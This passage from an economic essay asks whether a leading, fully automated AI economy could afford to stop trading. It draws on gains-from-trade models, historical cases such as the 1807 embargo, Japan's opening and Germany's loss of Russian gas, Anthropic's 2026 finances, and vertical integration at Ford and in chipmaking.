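The Philippines has not followed this pattern. The economist J.C. Punongbayan reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. Contact centres and related services added roughly 60,000 workers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that large-scale displacement of office workers should appear first in the Philippines and India, but Fortune reported that he saw no sign of it in their employment figures. Punongbayan is more cautious because hiring might have been faster without AI. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but reaching 2.14 million would still mean growth of about 4% a year, slightly more than in 2025.

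Both sets of figures could be right if companies are using AI to replace their domestic call-centre workers, who are the most expensive, while still sending much of the remaining work abroad. AI may then be replacing some labour, but not yet much imported labour.

More capable AI might increase demand for foreign workers for a time. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes a model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which the effect depends on what AI can do. If AI can do only routine work, poorer countries can use it for that work and move their best people to harder problems, so they specialize less in routine services. If AI can do expert work, the rich countries that have most of the computing power can use it as a large supply of additional experts, and they then need more routine work from abroad. Full automation would remove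 this extra demand, because AI could do the routine work as well.

AI labour can also flow from the leader to other economies. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose firms replace local workers with foreign AI agents. An accounting firm might serve more clients per paid hour, but part of its revenue would now go abroad. Once wages have fallen to the lowest level that workers will accept, using more agents in local services reduces the country's income. With Brazil's national accounts as a reference, it also reduces value added at constant prices if foreign suppliers capture more than about 15% of the cost saving, however cheap the agents are to run. The threshold is higher in export industries, at about 66%, because cheaper production can expand exports and so help pay for the agents.

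Levy Yeyati derived these results from a model and did not observe any firms replacing workers. They are still a useful warning about Ricardo's claim that both sides gain from trade. In Ricardo's model, workers displaced by imports move to another industry, whereas in Levy Yeyati's some stop working.

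## What a leader loses if trade stops

Ricardo's theory explains why a leading economy gains from trade, but not how much. Economists have estimated the amount from countries' import shares and from the rare cases in which a country almost stopped trading or suddenly started. Most estimates are below 10% of national income. But these are averages over everything a country imports, and a leader could lose far more if it had to go without just one import that its other industries needed.

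### The standard formula

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, proved that many different models of trade lead to the same formula for the share of real income that a country would lose in autarky:

*loss = 1 − λ<sup>1/ε</sup>*

Here λ is the share of spending on domestic goods, and ε is the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of importing cuts imports by about 5% relative to purchases of domestic goods. The loss is larger if a country imports more or if its buyers find it harder to switch.

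In 2000, domestically produced goods accounted for 93% of American spending, so λ was 0.93. With a trade elasticity ε of 5, λ<sup>1/ε</sup> is 0.986, so ending all trade would have cost the United States about 1.4% of its income. With ε at 10, the loss would have been about 0.7%.

Two of the same economists later reported larger figures. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, reviewed estimates ranging from 2% to 8% of GDP. Much of the range comes from how much detail a model includes, as these results for 2008 show:

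| Model of the American economy | Loss from autarky |
|---|---|
| One industry | 1.8% |
| Many industries | 4.4% |
| Many industries that buy inputs from one another | 8.3% |

A one-industry model uses an average elasticity, which hides the industries where imports are hard to replace. Suppose people always spend half their income on clothes and half on machinery, and imports make up 7% of each. If the elasticity ε is 10 for clothes and 1 for machinery, autarky lowers real income by 3.9%. Putting the average elasticity of 5.5 into the formula gives a loss of only 1.3%. Trade in inputs raises the loss further, because when foreign parts become more expensive, so do domestically made lorries and everything that firms deliver by lorry.

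Even the largest of these figures depends on elasticities that may not hold near autarky. Researchers usually estimate them from how purchases shift between foreign suppliers when tariffs or freight costs change. A factory can switch from German to Japanese machine tools more easily than it can do without foreign tools. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare accept that demand for imports may be much less elastic near autarky than under free trade.

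The formula also implies that a leader with 99% of world output would lose little if trade ended. If its trade balanced, the rest of the world could sell it goods worth only about 1% of its income, and losing them would cost it about 0.2% of its income. This estimate would be far too low if one of those goods were essential.

### Small inputs that hold up everything else

Two inputs are complements in production if having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If this elasticity is 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of an input leads firms to use only 0.5% less of it relative to other inputs. By contrast, in the simplest model behind the formula for autarky, a trade elasticity of 5 means an elasticity of substitution of 6 between home and foreign goods.

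Suppose that an imported input has a weight of 1% in production, which means that it accounts for 1% of costs at the start. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and with every quantity expressed as a fraction of its starting level, output is:

*output = 1 ÷ (0.01 ÷ supply of the import + 0.99 ÷ supply of everything else)*

Suppose the import accounts for 1% of costs and its supply falls to 1% of its starting level. The first term in the brackets rises from 0.01 to 1, and output falls to 1 ÷ 1.99, or about half its starting level.

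In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) used the general version of this equation to study what Germany would lose without Russian gas, which also had a weight of about 1%. The next table applies that version to shortages of different sizes. Each entry is the share of output that remains.

| Supply of the input that remains | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0 |
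|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97% | 80% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 64% | 50% |
| 10% | 98% | 92% | 13% | 10% |
| 1% | 95% | 50% | 1.3% | 1% |

Moll and colleagues emphasize the top row, where losing a fifth of the gas reduces output by a fifth if firms cannot substitute at all, but by only 2.7% if they can substitute even a tiny amount. The same amount of substitution helps much less in the lower rows. If firms lose nine tenths of the input, output still falls by almost nine tenths.

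Imported machines, unlike gas, keep working after imports stop, so a shortage develops only as they wear out or the economy outgrows them. If the leader kept all its foreign machines running but could add no more, and everything else grew a hundredfold, output would grow only fiftyfold at an elasticity of 0.5. Output could never grow more than a hundredfold, however many robots the leader built. A break in trade that looked harmless in its first year could therefore still stop a leader with a quarter of world output from reaching 99%, which would require growing almost 300-fold relative to everyone else.

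### The American embargo of 1807–09

The United States once came close to autarky by choice. In December 1807, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to protect American ships and sailors from seizure and to put pressure on Britain, which was stopping neutral ships during its war with France. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year.

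Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate the cost. The prices of the main exports fell by 27%, while import prices rose by about a third. At those prices, the imports of 1807 would have cost $113 million and that year's exports and shipping services would have earned $66 million, so Americans would have needed another $47 million to keep buying what they had bought before. After allowing for the imports that still arrived, and for people and firms switching to other goods, Irwin put the loss at $33 million, or about 5% of national income, with a range of 4.2% to 5.5%. An earlier version of the paper (Irwin, 2001) put the loss at 8%, so the result is sensitive to the method.

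Imports were then about 12.5% of national income. With ε at 5, the standard formula predicts a loss of only 2.6% from complete autarky. Matching Irwin's result requires an elasticity of about 2.7, which suggests that replacing imports within a year is much harder than the usual estimates imply. American manufacturers had little time to expand. An index of industrial production shows almost no change in import-competing industries in 1808, although it leaves out small workshops and household producers, which may have done better.

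However, nearly half of the imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine. Americans could still farm without these goods, so the embargo is a poor guide to the loss of an input that other production needs.

### Japan's opening after 1858

For more than two centuries, Japan allowed only a little trade with the Dutch and the Chinese. Western powers then forced it to open its ports, and within seven years it went from near autarky to almost free trade.

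*An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates how much extra income Japan would have needed in its last years of isolation to afford what it could have consumed with trade. Bernhofen and Brown took Japan's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, scaled them back to allow for economic growth, and valued them at the prices of the early 1850s. The imports were worth 0.22 gold ryo more per person than the exports, or about 8% to 9% of GDP. This is an upper limit, because making more silk and tea for export may have raised the cost of producing them.

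Woollen cloth and muskets account for almost two thirds of Japan's gain from trade. Japan imported so little of either during its isolation that Bernhofen and Brown had to estimate their prices in that period from a handful of Dutch sales. So the most valuable imports were those with few close substitutes at home, and their value is also the hardest to measure.

The study period ends before Japan began importing much Western machinery. Bernhofen and Brown think the longer-term effects of trade, which they did not measure, are probably much larger. An isolated AI leader would lose less from going without foreign technology than Japan did, because it would already have most of the best technology. It would still lack the best technology in any field where a foreign firm leads, as ASML does in lithography.

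### When Germany lost Russian gas

The German case comes closest to a test of complementarity, because industry leaders predicted that losing one input would bring down the rest of the economy. Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The following month, Moll, Schularick and several other economists forecast that losing this gas would reduce output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6% to 12%. Russia reduced its deliveries in June and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August.

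German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in earlier years. Output fell by almost 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in other industries. The chemical company BASF, whose chief executive had warned that a cutoff of Russian gas could destroy the economy, made less ammonia in Germany and imported some instead, including from its own foreign plants.

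Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the low forecast had proved right, but pointed out that such forecasts assume governments leave price signals alone. Germany mostly did so by basing its payments to households on their past gas use, so households still saved the full market price of any gas they cut.

Krebs and Weber (2025) argue in *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism* that Germany did not adjust smoothly. In their account, the crisis reduced output at least as much as the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic did, and it did lasting damage to industry. They also point out that Germany's net gas imports rose by 0.7% in 2022, because it bought gas elsewhere at almost any price and re-exported much less. Germany therefore never experienced the shortage that the forecasters had debated.

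Each side is assessing its own forecasts, since Krebs had predicted a loss of 12%. A loss that large is not credible, because it would mean that Germany would have grown by about 12% without the shock. But Krebs and Weber are right that the shock was milder than the phrase "losing Russian gas" suggests. Gas use fell by a fifth, which puts Germany in the top row of the table, where a little substitution greatly reduces the loss.

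Germany adapted to losing Russian gas largely by trading. It bought more gas from Norway and more liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere, and it imported goods that take a lot of gas to make. A leader that stopped trading with everyone could do none of this. The German case shows that a large economy can survive losing one supplier of an important input, but it gives little evidence about losing all of them.

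### Loss and replacement time

These cases suggest measuring dependence on an import with two numbers. One is the share of output that the leader loses while the import is missing. The other is the replacement time. If the loss stays constant until the leader has a home-made version, then:

*total loss, in years of output = share of output lost × replacement time in years*

The American embargo reduced output by 5% for 14 months, a total loss of about three weeks' output. Losing half of output for four years would add up to two years' output.

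The loss usually shrinks over time as people find substitutes. A glassmaker cannot convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight but may manage it within a year. When the lost imports are durable machines, though, the loss starts near zero and grows.

Full automation would mainly shorten the time a leader needs to replace lost imports. The leader could put millions of AI engineers to work on a machine it can no longer import, although they would still have to wait for factories to be built and tests to finish. The effect on the share of output lost is less clear. AI might find substitutes that people had missed, but an economy whose workers run on chips loses more from a chip shortage than one whose workers are human.

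Automation would also make each year of delay set the leader back further, because rivals could grow more in that time. If the leader cannot grow until it has replaced an import, the rivals' relative gain depends on how many times their output doubles before then. Suppose that replacement takes ten years and the rivals double their output every twenty years. They gain on the leader by a factor of 1.4. If automation cuts the replacement time to two years and the rivals' doubling time to one year, they gain by a factor of four, even though the leader replaces the import five times as fast.

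### Would a sudden break be worth it?

Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that a leading economy could withstand the loss of its imports. He imagines that the United States produces more than half of world output after full automation, then suddenly stops trading. He suggests that every country's output might fall by two-thirds, but the United States would still produce more than half of the world's total and could go on to outgrow everyone else.

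A threefold fall is far larger than any loss in the historical cases, but complementarity makes it possible. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would happen if the supply of a single input with a weight of 1% fell to 0.5% of its usual level. With an elasticity of 0.05, a fall to 26% would be enough.

The weaker assumption is that everyone loses equally. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of its output, it keeps its majority only if the rest of the world loses at least half. If it starts with 70%, a share Davidson thinks the United States might reach, the rest of the world would have to lose at least 22%. Other countries could limit their losses by continuing to trade with one another, as Germany did, but they would lose the leader's AI, which might be doing much of their work by then. Ending trade favours the leader only if other countries depend on its AI about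 as much as it depends on their goods.

Davidson also argues that the loss would be brief. If output eventually doubles every week, he writes, a few weeks of slower growth may seem worth accepting for economic dominance. Recovering from a threefold fall in output takes about 1.6 doublings, or 11 days if output doubles weekly and 19 months if it doubles yearly. Recovery would take longer if growth slows when an economy shrinks, as it does in Davidson's own model, where an economy reduced to a third of its size needs almost three of its earlier doubling times to recover.

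Both calculations leave out the time the leader may need to replace the missing import before it can grow again. An economy that doubles every week needs its essential inputs to double about as fast. Foreign suppliers that still relied on human workers could not keep up, so the leader would have to replace them before it reached that speed. By then it would have little left to replace, so a break in trade would set it back only a few weeks. Earlier, when it still needed foreign machines, it might be growing at 10% a year, and making up a threefold fall would take more than eleven years.

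The public might not accept even a much smaller loss. The House of Representatives approved the embargo of 1807 by 82 votes to 45. Fourteen months later, after a loss of about 5% and no concessions from Britain, it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it.

Davidson's argument is stronger if decoupling is gradual, which he considers especially plausible. The leader would keep buying abroad while it built up production at home, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall. Suppose it spends 1% of its income on an import and can make a home version at three times the price. If it moves a fifth of its purchases home each year, the extra cost rises by 0.4% of income a year, to 2% after five years. That is a small loss for a leader growing at 10% a year.

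This only works if foreign suppliers keep selling to the leader until its home version is ready. The leader could protect itself by stockpiling, as Germany did when it filled its gas stores before and during the cutoff, but a stockpile runs down quickly in a fast-growing economy. If the leader's use of a part doubled every year, a stock equal to ten years of current use would last only about three years.

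## Market size and increasing returns

A leader that stopped trading would lose customers as well as suppliers. That could raise its costs, because many industries have *increasing returns*, meaning that their average cost falls, or their productivity rises, as production grows. If a leading economy with a quarter of world output produced only for itself, it would make less of many goods, and those goods would cost more to make until the home market had grown.

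### From a village nailmaker to Romer's ideas

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can divide up their work. In his example, a nailmaker could make 300,000 nails a year, but a remote district in the Scottish Highlands might not buy even 1,000, which was one day's output. Nobody there could live by making nails alone, so the local blacksmith did every kind of ironwork.

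Allyn Young (1928), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, applied the same reasoning to equipment. He wrote that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fit out a factory with special tools to build a hundred cars. He also saw that a larger market justifies better tools, which raise output and so give people more to spend on the products of other industries. A leader can therefore enlarge its home market by producing more.

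George Stigler (1951) argued in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* that firms in a small industry have to make many of their own tools and materials, because no specialist could find enough customers. As the industry grows, firms hand these tasks over to specialists who serve all of them. ASML is one such specialist, and it sells to chipmakers around the world. An American equivalent that sold only to factories in the United States would have fewer customers to pay for its research.

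Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained why ideas produce increasing returns. Because any number of factories can share a design, a country that doubles its factories, workers and materials can double its output with the ideas it already has. If it also finds new ideas, its output more than doubles. The extra factories can all be at home, so a leader that grew to four times its size could use a design on as large a scale as the whole world does today.

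Full automation would remove part of Smith's limit. A robot could make a year's supply of nails in a day and load the software for another trade the next morning. Young's limit would mostly remain, because a press that stamps the doors of one car model is idle when nobody wants that model.

### How much a smaller market costs

Scale lowers costs in at least three ways, and a leader confined to its home market would lose something on each.

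**Fixed costs.** A firm pays for a design once, however many units it sells:

*average cost = development cost ÷ units sold + cost of making one more unit*

Suppose a new motor costs $100 million to develop and $100 to make. If the whole world buys 4 million, the average cost is $125. If the leading AI economy makes only the 1 million it needs itself, the average cost is $200, or 60% more. Prototypes and tests would still cost money, but cheap AI engineers could lower the development cost. If they cut it to $20 million, the leader's average cost would be $120, less than the $125 the world pays now.

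**Learning by doing.** The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. If total cost follows the same rule, splitting the world market has these effects:

| Producer's cumulative output, as a share of the world's | Cost per unit (whole world = 100) |
|---|---|
| Whole world | 100 |
| Three quarters (everyone except the leader) | 110 |
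| A half | 125 |
| A quarter (the leader alone) | 156 |

The leader is two doublings behind a producer that serves everyone, so its costs are 56% higher. They are about 42% higher than those of the rest of the world, which has also lost some customers. If the leader's output doubles every year, it reaches today's world cost in two years, but it would stay behind if foreign output also doubled every year. If foreign output doubled only every four years, the leader would have more experience than everyone else combined in just over two years.

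The handicap is much larger for a machine the leader has never made. If a foreign supplier has already built 1,000 of them, the leader is about ten doublings behind, and its first machine costs roughly nine times as much. It could build dozens at once to catch up, but workers building the second machine cannot learn from faults not yet found in the first. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that one based on cumulative output did only slightly better than one based on time. A leader that squeezed several doublings into a month should therefore not count on the usual fall in cost.

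But producers also learn from one another. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) and found that costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. Firms learned three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one made by another firm, and they learned as much from foreign firms as from other domestic ones. If the leader is treated as a single firm with a quarter of world output, the other three quarters add as much learning as another quarter of its own. It then has the equivalent of half of world output, which puts it only one doubling behind and makes its costs 25% higher. But some of this learning probably came from shared equipment suppliers and engineers who changed jobs, and a leader that broke off contact would lose that part.

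**Variety.** A larger market can support more specialists, each making an input that suits its users better. In a standard model, with the same total quantity of inputs:

*output is proportional to (number of varieties)<sup>1/(σ − 1)</sup>*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between varieties. If σ is 5 and the leader can support only a quarter as many specialists as the world does, its output falls by 29%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the leader's firms had been using foreign inputs as heavily as domestic ones. With the American import share in 2000, the same model gives a loss of 1.8%. The 29% figure is a better guide for an industry such as chipmaking, whose specialists are spread across many countries.

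These handicaps depend on how much the leader produces, not on its share of the world total. If its economy grew fourfold, its home market would be as large as today's world market. That would take 47 years at 3% annual growth but just over five at 30%. A small home market is therefore mainly a problem for a leader that leaves world trade before its growth has accelerated.

### Would an automated economy run out of customers?

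If machines did all the work, most people would have no wages to spend, but that alone would not force the leader to find buyers abroad. Whoever owns the machines would receive the income and could spend it on consumption or on more machines.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with machines worth 200, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. People consume 75 and invest 25. Replacing worn-out machines takes 20 of the investment, so the stock of machines grows by 5, or 2.5%. Now suppose automation shifts income to owners who consume only 20 and invest 80. The stock then grows by 60, or 30%. If labour is no longer scarce, output can grow as fast as the stock of machines. Domestic buyers purchase all of the output. The mathematician John von Neumann described an economy like this in the 1930s, in which everything beyond the workers' necessities goes back into production.

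The weak point is that owners have to want the machines. A firm builds a robot factory because it expects to sell robots, and the buyers of those robots expect to sell something too. If owners doubted that the eventual output would sell, they might stop investing, and the economy would slump with its factories idle. A government could prevent this by taxing the owners and giving the money to people who would spend it, or by buying the machines itself. A leading country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have its own reason to keep investing.

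Foreign customers would be a poor substitute for these policies. If the leader exports goods and imports others of equal value, it has as much to sell at home as before. If it exports without importing, it is lending to foreigners, who must keep borrowing for the sales to continue. Foreign demand also becomes small relative to the leader's output as the leader grows. Once the leader produces 90% of world output, the rest of the world could buy only 11% of what it makes, even by spending all their income on its exports.

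### Foreign sales as finance

Unlike a country, a company has to pay its suppliers whether or not the economy as a whole has enough demand. AI developers pay for much of their computing power out of worldwide sales. Anthropic disclosed its finances in November 2026 as part of its plan to list on the stock market. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power under expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending,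 nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

Anthropic's revenue from January to September was $23.5 billion in the United States and $9.8 billion abroad, according to *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. The foreign share is larger at older technology companies such as Microsoft (Stock Analysis, *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*).

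| Company | Period | Total revenue | Share from outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 29% |
| Microsoft | Year to September 2025 | $293.8 billion | 49% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | 2025 | $402.8 billion | 52% |

The figures for Microsoft and Alphabet cover all their sales, including office software and advertising, so they do not measure foreign demand for AI. They still show where the companies get money they can spend on data centres, including profits from older products.

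About a third of Anthropic's revenue came from outside the United States in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That share later fell because American sales grew even faster than foreign ones. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion. Foreign sales in that period still equalled about half of this amount.

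If Anthropic lost all its foreign customers, its American sales would have to grow by 42% to make up for them. Its total revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace American sales would make up the loss within three months. However, growth is slowing, down from 144% in the second quarter. At 10% a quarter, making up the loss would take about eleven months.

The payments Anthropic has promised would make such a delay hard to afford. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would bring in about $68 billion, about $48 billion of it from American customers. Without foreign customers, Anthropic would be about $22 billion short before paying its employees. It could cover that from its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, but the commitments then rise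 to an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

Investors could fill the gap, and some of them are foreign too. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC jointly led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX of Abu Dhabi also helped lead it. So far Anthropic has hardly needed investors' money for its running costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Sacra estimates the total raised at about $125 billion, but on either figure customers have paid for most of the computing power Anthropic has used.

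For the United States as a whole, these sums are manageable. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 are about $105 billion a year, or roughly a third of one percent of American output. Several companies are making similar commitments, but American investors or the government could finance much more than they do now if they thought it important. Foreign revenue also pays for imports, and it is harder to replace in that role. ASML will accept dollars for a lithography machine only because its owners and employees can spend them.

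The leader may lose foreign revenue without choosing to. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that the United States could stop it from serving customers with links to China, and that China could restrict access to American models. Losing a market suddenly would be much worse than outgrowing it gradually for a company that has signed contracts for years of computing power.

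### Foreign researchers, data and users

The rest of the world also produces most new ideas. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers in 2018, about a sixth of them in the United States. If the leader left world trade, it could still read about discoveries published in foreign journals, but it would lose access to those that foreign firms keep secret and reveal only through the products they sell.

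Once AI can do research, the leader could make up its shortfall of researchers with chips. If each AI researcher is as good as a human one, the United States would need about six times its present number of researchers to match the world's present total, or 2.6 doublings. But copies of one model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If research output therefore rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the United States would need 36 times as many, or 5.2 doublings. If the number doubled every year, matching the world's present output would take less than three years in the first case and a little over five in the second. Overtaking other countries would take longer, because they would be adding AI researchers too.

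Anthropic's plans depend on this kind of research. Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI. Rijo quotes the amended filing's warning that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Sacra describes an experiment that gives an idea of what AI researchers cost. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 copies of Claude had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system. Together they worked for about 20,000 hours, as long as one person works in ten years, and used 210 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price Sacra lists, they would cost $10,500, or about 50 cents an hour. An hour of an agent's time is not equal to an hour of a biologist's, and scientists still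 do not know what the enzymes do. But at this price a leader could afford a great many AI researchers before it needed foreign researchers, and it would probably run short of laboratories first.

Foreign users add less than their numbers suggest if they do much the same things as users at home. Anthropic's foreign sales are 42% as large as its American sales. If usage is proportional to sales, and each doubling of user data cuts a model's errors by 10%, the foreign data cut errors by only about 5%. Data that the leader could not collect at home are worth more. A disease that affects one person in ten million has about 34 sufferers in the United States and more than 800 worldwide, and more chips would not increase either number. Data on foreign patients would help the leader's doctors, though its economy could grow without those data.

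For a leader trying to replace its imports, the most valuable foreign data are the operating records of the factories that make those goods. The firms that own the factories have strong reasons to keep these records private, but they may share some with an AI model they use to diagnose a machine that keeps failing, if their contract protects the data. A leader that stopped selling AI abroad would no longer see its suppliers' problems while it was still trying to learn how to solve them.

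## Vertical integration in firms, from River Rouge to chipmaking

A leading economy that stops importing has to learn to make what it used to buy abroad. Companies have tried to do the same through *vertical integration*, in which one firm owns successive stages of production instead of buying from suppliers. Ford once made its own steel, glass and tyres, and Elon Musk's companies are now trying to make their own chips. Integrated firms still buy a great deal from other firms in their own country, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to learn a supplier's work than of how much trade a country needs.

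### Why firms make or buy

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that buying costs more than the price, because a buyer has to find suppliers, negotiate contracts and check what arrives. A manager can avoid some of these costs by giving an employee instructions, but managers make more mistakes as they take on more tasks. Coase concluded that a firm should grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market.

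Suppose that arranging to buy any part costs a carmaker $8. Overseeing in-house production costs $3 for the first part, $4 for the second, and $1 more for each part after that, because the managers are stretched. The carmaker should make five parts itself. The sixth costs the same either way, and it should buy the rest.

Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), emphasized the danger of *hold-up*, in which one side exploits the other's dependence to renegotiate a deal. Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on a press tool that fits only one carmaker's doors and would fetch $1 million as scrap. The carmaker has promised $12 million for its use. Once the tool exists, the carmaker can offer $2 million, and the supplier still does better by accepting than by scrapping the tool. A supplier that expects this will refuse to buy the tool, so the carmaker may have to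 own it. The supplier could also hold up the carmaker by threatening to stop deliveries just before a new model goes on sale.

Making things in house can weaken the incentive to cut costs. An independent supplier keeps the savings, while the head of a division may get only a small bonus. Williamson thought head office could not credibly promise to intervene in its divisions only when that would help. Because head office controls the accounts, it can take a division's savings the following year, which gives the division less reason to look for them. Managers also spend time competing for budgets and hiding bad news from their superiors.

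Friedrich Hayek pointed out a different difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, and the people who have it cannot easily pass it to a central planner. Hayek was criticizing socialist planning, but the head office of a large firm has the same difficulty.

### River Rouge and Fordlandia

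Henry Ford wanted to control everything that went into his cars. Between 1917 and 1928 he built the Rouge complex near Detroit, which had ore docks, coke ovens, steel furnaces, rolling mills, glass furnaces, a tyre plant and, for a time, a paper mill. It had 15.8 million square feet of floor space, 120 miles of conveyors and 100 miles of railway track, according to *History & Timeline* by The Henry Ford, the museum he founded. At its peak in the 1930s, more than 100,000 people worked there, 5,000 of them on maintenance. Each day they smelted over 1,500 tons of iron and made 500 tons of glass, and a car left the line every 49 seconds.

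Ford also bought a railway to improve deliveries and sometimes sold surplus electricity from the Rouge's power plant to the city, according to Clio's *Ford River Rouge Plant*. The company never managed to supply its own rubber, so Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Ford River Rouge Complex* exaggerates when it describes Ford's vertical integration as complete.

Rubber was a clear case of the danger Williamson described. In 1922 Britain restricted exports from its Asian colonies, which grew most of the world's rubber, to raise the price. Ford responded by acquiring about 2.5 million acres of Brazilian rainforest, where his company began building a plantation town called Fordlandia in 1928 (Greg Grandin, *Fordlandia*, 2009). Managers planted the trees close together, as growers did in Asia. But the Amazon, unlike Asia, had a native fungus that attacks rubber leaves, and it spread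 quickly from tree to tree. Workers rioted in 1930 over the conditions managers imposed. A second plantation at Belterra did somewhat better, but in 1945 the company sold both to the Brazilian government for about $250,000, after spending roughly $20 million.

AI botanists might have foreseen the blight, but they would still have had to wait about seven years for the trees to produce rubber, so one failed planting could have set them back most of a decade. Finding a substitute was much faster. After Japan captured the Asian plantations in 1942, American companies, with government money and shared patents, increased their output of synthetic rubber from very little in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1945. A leading AI economy cut off from an import may do better to invent a replacement than to produce the original itself.

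Ford gradually gave up most of what it had integrated. The Detroit Historical Society's *Ford Rouge Complex* lists the ore mines, timberland and steelmaking among the businesses Ford gave up, and reports that about 6,000 people worked at the site in 2018.

| Input | What Ford owned | What Ford did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rail transport | Detroit, Toledo and Ironton Railroad | Sold it in 1929 |
| Rubber | Two plantations in Brazil | Sold them in 1945 |
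| Steel | Furnaces and mills at the Rouge | Sold them in 1989 |
| Many car parts | Its components division | Made it a separate company, Visteon, in 2000 |

Vertical integration made it expensive for Ford to change models. When it replaced the Model T in 1927, it stopped production for about six months and had to rebuild or replace thousands of machine tools, as David Hounshell describes in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984). General Motors used more flexible machinery and overtook Ford. General-purpose robots would make such a change easier, although they would still need new dies and moulds.

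Ford also had trouble telling whether its operations were worth keeping. By the time Henry Ford II took over in 1945, the company's accounts were so poor that one department reportedly estimated its bills by weighing the invoices. A company that buys steel can compare several offers, while one that makes its own has to work out the cost itself. Outside suppliers could also sell to several carmakers and spread their fixed costs over more units.

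### How chipmaking split up

Early chip companies such as Fairchild and Texas Instruments designed and manufactured their own chips and even built some of the equipment. Specialists took over the equipment first, and by the 1980s most chipmakers bought their lithography machines. The lithography company ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of the Dutch companies Philips and ASM International. Design and manufacturing separated next. Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 as a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. This made it possible to start a chip company without a factory, as Nvidia did in 1993.

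The cost of a factory was one reason for the split. A leading-edge factory now costs around $20 billion, so a company that needs only a tenth of the output cannot afford to build one. TSMC can fill a factory with orders from many companies. It also promised not to design chips, so customers could show it their designs without worrying that it would compete with them.

The split also required a way to pass on knowledge. A foundry gives its customers design rules, which specify, for example, how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one. Engineers who follow the rules can design a chip that the foundry can make, even if they know little about the manufacturing process. TSMC could therefore keep its most valuable knowledge secret while selling the use of it.

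Intel kept design and manufacturing together, and for decades it had the best factories in the world. But its 10-nanometre manufacturing process reached volume production about three years late, in 2019. Intel had designed its processors for its own factories, so the delay held them back too. Its rival AMD had spun off its factories in 2009 and could move its best processors to TSMC. By 2024, when Intel lost $18.8 billion, TSMC was making some of Intel's processors.

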